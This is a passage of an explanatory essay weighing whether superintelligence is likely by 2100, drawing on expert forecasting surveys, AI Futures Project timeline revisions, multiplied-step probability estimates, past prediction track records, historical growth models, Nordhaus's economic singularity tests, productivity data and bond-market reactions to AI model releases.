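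In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as they do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 80 percent from both groups. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

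These dates are all conditional on human-level AI arriving before 2100. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8, the chance that it does, gives an overall chance of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

The institute also asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that its impact would be comparable to that of electricity and an 11 percent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The second comparison is close to what Vinge had in mind, though an AI could be superintelligent for years before it had such an effect.

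Some of the panel's questions are hard to interpret because they ask what other panelists will say. In 2025, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best described AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But someone might answer 23 percent because they are certain the panel will split 23 to 77, or because they see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the mistake (comment on *Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

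In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 depended heavily on the form of the question. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Forecasts of human-level AI are probably less sensitive to the form of the question, because people find it easier to express a probability near one half than a very small one.

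### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model to forecast AI progress and then adjusts the results by judgement. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then increase very quickly. The project has since changed its forecasts to later dates. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that its leader, Kokotajlo, now expected these developments years later than he had before. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

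A forecaster's most likely year for an event and their median year can be far apart. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and every later year a slightly smaller one. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2027 is still small, and the median might be 2031.

During 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. An *automated coder* is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a more advanced AI, so good that the company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

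| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the change in April. Newly tested models had done better than they expected, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how often METR's time horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take one year, not three. Small changes like these can move the forecast date a lot. If ten doublings remain, the faster doubling brings the date forward by 15 months. Reducing the target from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings it forward by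 about six more months.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates only slightly earlier and said the team felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, there had been less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland and colleagues then moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows the work. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

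The November change was large compared with the two or three years that the team had expected to wait, which suggests that their earlier ranges were too narrow, although changing a forecast after learning something new doesn't necessarily make a forecaster unreliable. Even a good forecaster should expect about one in 25 events given a 4 percent chance to happen. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They also used several simpler methods to calculate new dates, which ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These calculations agree partly because many of them use the same figures from Anthropic.

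The changes hardly matter for H2, since every date in the table is at least 68 years before the deadline, though they matter a great deal to anyone preparing for superintelligence in the next few years. The probability of H2 depends on how likely progress is to stop short of superintelligence for the rest of the century, and a model that extends current trends is little help in estimating that.

### Multiplying the steps

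Some forecasters divide the route to the singularity into steps and multiply their probabilities. In about 2010, the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, used three steps. A is the creation of human-level AI within 100 years, B is that this AI quickly makes itself far more intelligent than people, and C is that the world changes beyond recognition as a result. Because B requires A and C requires B:

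P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Justifying a probability outside these ranges would, he thought, require a better understanding of intelligence than anyone had. The product of the three factors ranges from 0.2 to 73 percent. With the narrower ranges he considered more moderate, it is between about 1 and 50 percent.

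H2 doesn't require C, and it doesn't require B to happen quickly. If we leave out C, the other two factors give a widest range of 1 to 81 percent and a moderate range of 4 to 64 percent. So Nielsen's ranges rule out near-certainty that H2 is true, but little else.

A commenter objected that the result depends on how many steps people choose to count. Splitting the last step in two and giving each half a range of 0.2 to 0.9 changes the range for the whole step from 0.2–0.9 to 0.04–0.81, although nothing in the world has changed. Nielsen answered that the formula holds for any number of steps. That is correct, but anyone who divides a step then has to give the parts higher probabilities than the whole.

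This becomes a serious problem when there are many steps. If each of ten steps has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. Ten guesses that people would often consider cautious and slightly optimistic therefore imply that the project will almost certainly fail. The calculation is correct only if 60 percent is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, and if there is no way round a step that fails.

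If the steps depend on one another, so that success in the first raises the chance of each later step to 90 percent, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9⁹, or 23 percent. If the steps are instead independent but engineers have a 50 percent chance of getting around any step that fails, each step has an effective chance of 80 percent, and the overall chance is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent.

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to survive six stages, with a 50 percent chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anybody thought, and should have a better than even chance in the sixth.

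Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite this example in their own ten-step estimate and say they have avoided the mistake. They estimated the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, first by 2043 and then by 2100:

| Step, given the earlier ones | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
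| It costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Robots are cheap and capable | 60% | 90% |
| There are enough chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| No war stops it | 70% | 90% |
| No pandemic stops it | 90% | 95% |
| No depression stops it | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted some of their figures for dependence between events. For example, they gave war and regulation higher probabilities if AI is close to success, because rival countries and frightened workers would react. They expect most of the obstacles to matter much less by 2100, since there will be time to build factories and recover from a war.

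The paper's figures for 2100 are surprisingly favourable to H2. The last five steps concern regulation, wars and other disruptions, most of which H2 excludes by assuming unhampered progress. Multiplying the probabilities of the other steps gives 57 percent. A superintelligence also wouldn't need cheap robots or low running costs, and removing those steps leaves only the algorithms and the chips, with a combined chance of 84 percent. That is too high, because the step about costs partly measures whether anyone can build powerful enough computers. Both figures also leave out the progress needed to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Still, they imply that unhampered progress will probably lead to human-level AI by 2100, even though people cite the paper for its estimate of less than 1 percent.

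### How past predictions turned out

Early predictions of human-level AI were much too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quote both as failed predictions. Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 also failed, as did Vinge's prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. Vinge also gave a wider range, which ends in 2030 and has not yet passed.

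In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions and found that many put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. That is a reason to doubt the surveyed researchers' latest date of 2042, which was 18 years away when they gave it. But in 2016 they gave a date 45 years away, so their predictions haven't always fallen in that range.

Most recent forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months or so with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

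The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers' median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 30 percent or less. Todd himself had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

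Even short-term forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

People who expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 volunteers, half of whom expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030:

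| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

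They were close on most of the benchmarks, but far off on revenue and public opinion, where they had less data to extend.

Cotra's 2020 report is harder to score because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the report's main assumptions have held up well but that its dates, centred on the 2050s, now look about twenty years too late. The dates are known only to be later than those that well-informed people give now.

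### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The forecasters have considered much the same evidence about computing power, algorithms and missing ideas that a reader may already have weighed. For that reader, their 80 percent isn't a separate reason to believe in human-level AI by 2100. It should change the reader's mind only to the extent that the forecasters know something the reader doesn't, or judge the evidence better. Researchers do know more about how the systems work, but their answers about occupations and tasks differ by 56 years, so their knowledge evidently doesn't determine a date.

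We also can't correct the forecasts by moving them all in one direction. Someone who had learned from Simon and Minsky to expect delays would have done very badly in 2026. The researchers' date for every task has moved earlier in each new survey, but this is only weak evidence that it will do so again, because three surveys in a row would move the same way by chance one time in four.

The forecasts are more useful as a check on extreme confidence. The tournament groups and the panel put human-level AI by 2100 at 75 to 87 percent, and even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put their more demanding version at 41 percent. Anyone who puts the probability at 1 percent or 99 percent should be able to explain what all these forecasters have overlooked.

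Accurate short-term forecasts don't show who is right about the long term. Epoch AI found that volunteers who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Someone who thinks machines will only master tasks whose results a computer can check could have predicted all the 2025 benchmark scores correctly and still expect no superintelligence by 2100.

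## What economic growth and financial markets show

If machines were about to take over most thinking, the economy and the prices of long-term investments might already show signs of it. Economists have proposed several tests for such signs. Investment prices have an advantage over surveys because investors lose money when they are wrong. But most of the tests cover only the next few decades, so they are better at detecting an early arrival of superintelligence than at distinguishing H1 from H2.

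### The curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and the population grows without limit. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe this would happen but wanted people to pay attention to population growth.

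The curve matched the old estimates to within about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. For a while the real population grew faster than the curve predicted, and in 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

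| Year | Formula, start of year | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 11.6 billion | 7 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The formula requires the population growth rate to keep rising. For 2020, it gives about 14 percent a year, a rate that would need every woman of childbearing age to have a baby roughly every 20 months. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.2 percent in 1964 and has since fallen below 1 percent.

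*End of the world in 2026?* says the model failed because it ignored finite resources. Von Foerster had left them out on purpose, because he thought that people who communicate can cooperate to overcome shortages. Shortages didn't cause population growth to slow in the 1960s, although they would certainly have prevented it from continuing to infinity. Birth rates fell most in countries with plenty of food, as people became richer, moved to cities and gained access to contraception.

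The failure is a good reason to distrust a curve that fits past data well when nobody knows whether the cause of the trend will last. It does not count against H2, which is not about population.

### Thousands of years of accelerating growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained why the curve had fitted for so long. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves faster when the population is larger. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people rather than richer ones. The growth rate of the population was therefore proportional to its size:

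growth rate of P = k × P

When P doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The solution is P = 1/(k(T − t)), which is nearly von Foerster's formula and becomes infinite in the year T.

Kremer also tested the idea on regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have been the most advanced when Europeans began crossing the oceans around 1500. As he expected, Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is suggestive, but there are only a handful of regions, and they differed in many ways besides population, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

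The loop broke when families responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) describes this as a singularity that was cancelled in 1960. But if machines could do research, a richer world could build more of them, and the loop would resume without anyone having more children.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, avoided the break in the population data by modelling the value of world output. His 2020 model allowed for random shocks and was fitted to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not take this date literally, but he thought the result showed that steady growth is not the natural state of the world economy, and that both explosive growth and collapse deserve attention. Growth in world output has also slowed, from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in recent decades.

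Ancient population data are very poor. Published estimates of the world's population range from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC, and from about 170 million to 400 million for the year 1. Average growth over those ten thousand years could therefore have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.06 percent a year. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that, with data this uncertain, there is little evidence of smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Growth may instead have jumped a few times, for example when people took up farming and again when they built factories.

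If Garfinkel is right, AI could still cause another jump, but its date can't be predicted by fitting a curve to the earlier jumps. Even if the smooth version is right, it describes only what happens when the number of researchers grows with output. Whether machines can become researchers is part of the dispute between H1 and H2, and that question can't be settled with ancient population figures.

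### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, searched modern data for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. He defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, fast enough for the economy to double in less than four years. He pointed out that better computers don't necessarily speed up growth, because electronic output can't replace goods such as food. Their effect depends on how easily information can replace labour and materials.

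On the consumers' side, he asked whether people spend a growing share of their money on the things that get cheaper fastest. If they don't, slowly improving services such as nursing and haircuts take up more and more of the economy and hold back its growth. In data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, spending shifted slightly towards those that improved slowly, which reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

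On the producers' side, Nordhaus used a standard equation:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital's efficiency + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Suppose the efficiency of capital grows by 10 percent a year, the amount of capital grows by 3 percent a year and the number of workers stays the same. Output then grows by 5.2 percent a year if α is 40 percent and by 10.4 percent if α is 80 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, α rises as machines improve, and the faster growth pays for more machines, which raises growth further. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls and better machines eventually add little to growth.

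This led Nordhaus to propose six tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* kept only three of them, and the last column of the table gives its July 2026 ratings.

| What should happen before an explosion | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, close to 1 | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity grows faster | No | Neutral |
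| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, could go either way |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Yes | One strong, two mild |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | No | Dropped, hard to measure |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. At the rate the share has risen since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The test based on information technology gave a date more than a century away. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of output in American business has fallen to 53 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. If the other 47 percent goes to capital and its share keeps rising by Nordhaus's 0.47 points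 a year, it will reach 80 percent in about 70 years, still close to 2100.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. It rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab compares each indicator with what would have been likely if its trend had gone flat in 2010. Both shares were rising long before ChatGPT and kept rising, so their ratings don't show that AI has changed anything.

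Other models give much earlier dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts Nordhaus's result with a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues, in which world output could be growing by more than 30 percent a year in 2045. That model assumes AI will automate more work as computing power grows. Nordhaus extended trends from a period when machines could do much less.

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post replying to Nordhaus, accepts that his tests count against a singularity soon. Its author would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 percent on economic arguments alone, but would still give an early one a meaningful probability. The tests don't seem to support a stronger conclusion. In Nordhaus's example, where the elasticity is 1.25, growth goes "off the charts" only after about 70 years, so an economy could be on that path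 now without looking unusual. His tests also concern the effects of superintelligence on output, which might come long after superintelligence itself.

### What AI has done to output so far

So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through the building of data centres and the accompanying rise in share prices. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports estimates that companies' spending on AI accounted for between none and 92 percent of the country's growth in 2025. The main disagreement is about imports. If a shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, American GDP rises by only about $500. Most of the equipment in a data centre also comes from abroad, so spending on it adds less to GDP than the amount spent.

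*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. The building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose brought the total to 0.6 percent.

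Those figures measure spending on AI, and a stadium-building boom could have had the same effect. Productivity is more relevant to whether machines are replacing human thought. The Tribune reports that output per hour in American business has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Over nearly seven years, the difference adds up to about 5 percent more output per hour.

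Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newest national figures showed signs of gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pickup mostly to causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the overall change. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". The evidence fits a small effect that may be growing. Even if AI had caused the whole increase of 0.7 points a year, growth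 would be far below 20 percent.

An economy as ordinary as today's is very weak evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2100. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 40 percent to H1, 20 percent to superintelligence by 2035, and 40 percent to H2 with a later arrival. The probability of seeing such an economy might be 98 percent under H1 or late arrival, and 70 percent under early arrival, since companies take years to adopt new machines. After seeing the figures, this person should lower the probability of early arrival from 20 to 15 percent, but the probability of H2 as a whole only from 60 to 58 percent.

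### Why interest rates should rise first

Financial market prices could react long before output does, because they depend on what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to gauge those expectations.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save, since an extra $1,000 will mean less to them then than it does now. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save for that time either. In both cases they would rather spend or borrow, and lenders can charge more. In a simple form, the real interest rate is:

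r = ρ + p + γ × g

Here ρ measures people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, g at 2 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. It rises to 11 percent if people expect 10 percent growth, and to 8 percent if they expect 2 percent growth and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction.

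Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or these loans are badly mispriced. Anyone who believes they are mispriced can try to profit by borrowing at today's rates.

Rates have risen somewhat since then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab classed the ten-year real rate as neutral in an earlier version of its tracker and now counts it as mild evidence. But rates also rise when governments borrow more, or when companies compete for money to build data centres, as they are doing now.

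The effect can also be too small to notice. If investors see a 20 percent chance that growth will jump from 2 to 10 percent twenty years from now, then with the numbers above, the interest rate on a 30-year bond would rise only from 3 to about 3.4 percent. If they were certain of the jump, the rate would be about 5.7 percent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth within a couple of decades, but investors may still see a substantial chance of it, though below half.

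Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI leads to expensive treatments that add decades to people's lives, money may be worth more to them in the future, so they should save. Fear of unemployment could also make people save more and push interest rates down.

The greatest difficulty for H1 and H2 is the length of the bonds. A 30-year bond bought today pays its last interest in 2056, so its price would be the same whether investors expected superintelligence in 2070 or never. Austria has sold bonds that run past 2100, but they are not protected against inflation, and doubts about the euro over a century could easily hide any effect of AI on their price.

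### Bond yields around model releases

A narrower test looks only at the weeks around AI news, which excludes some of the other influences on interest rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bond yields around 15 release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen, but they fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points.

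The July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Some of the fall came before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to certain models. The result did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

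Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around those where the date had moved earlier. In a simple model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extinction and unlimited wealth have the same effect in the model, because an investor has no use for a bond in either case.

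These numbers are hard to believe as they stand. If all 30 releases had lasting effects of this size, they would have reduced expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is most of the growth normally expected in rich countries. It would be strange if investors had become so gloomy while paying record prices for AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy bonds with it. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also argues that yields can fall without growth expectations falling, because good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

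In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell after companies released models kept under their own control, but rose after releases of models that anyone can download. This fits the explanation about wealthy savers, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can run. If that explanation is right, bond prices depend partly on who will profit from AI, which is a separate question from how capable it will become. The studies are fairly good evidence that investors take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously, but they can't show whether or when investors expect superintelligence.

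### Shares and investment

High prices for AI shares may reflect demand for insurance against a singularity as well as confidence that one is coming. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a singularity in which AI companies become a larger part of the economy while ordinary households' share of consumption shrinks. A worker who fears losing a job to AI therefore has a reason to buy AI shares even at a high price, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. A rise in share prices could mean that investors think a singularity is more likely, or only that they have become more afraid of one.

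Companies' spending is harder to explain as insurance. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice as much in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. To explain this spending, they assume booms that each make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, and their model implies high but very uncertain economic growth.

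The companies could be wrong, as many railway investors were in the nineteenth century. They could also earn their money back without superintelligence, by selling enough ordinary AI. Most of the money goes on chips that will be out of date within a decade, so a company can justify buying them without a view on what AI will be able to do in 2100.
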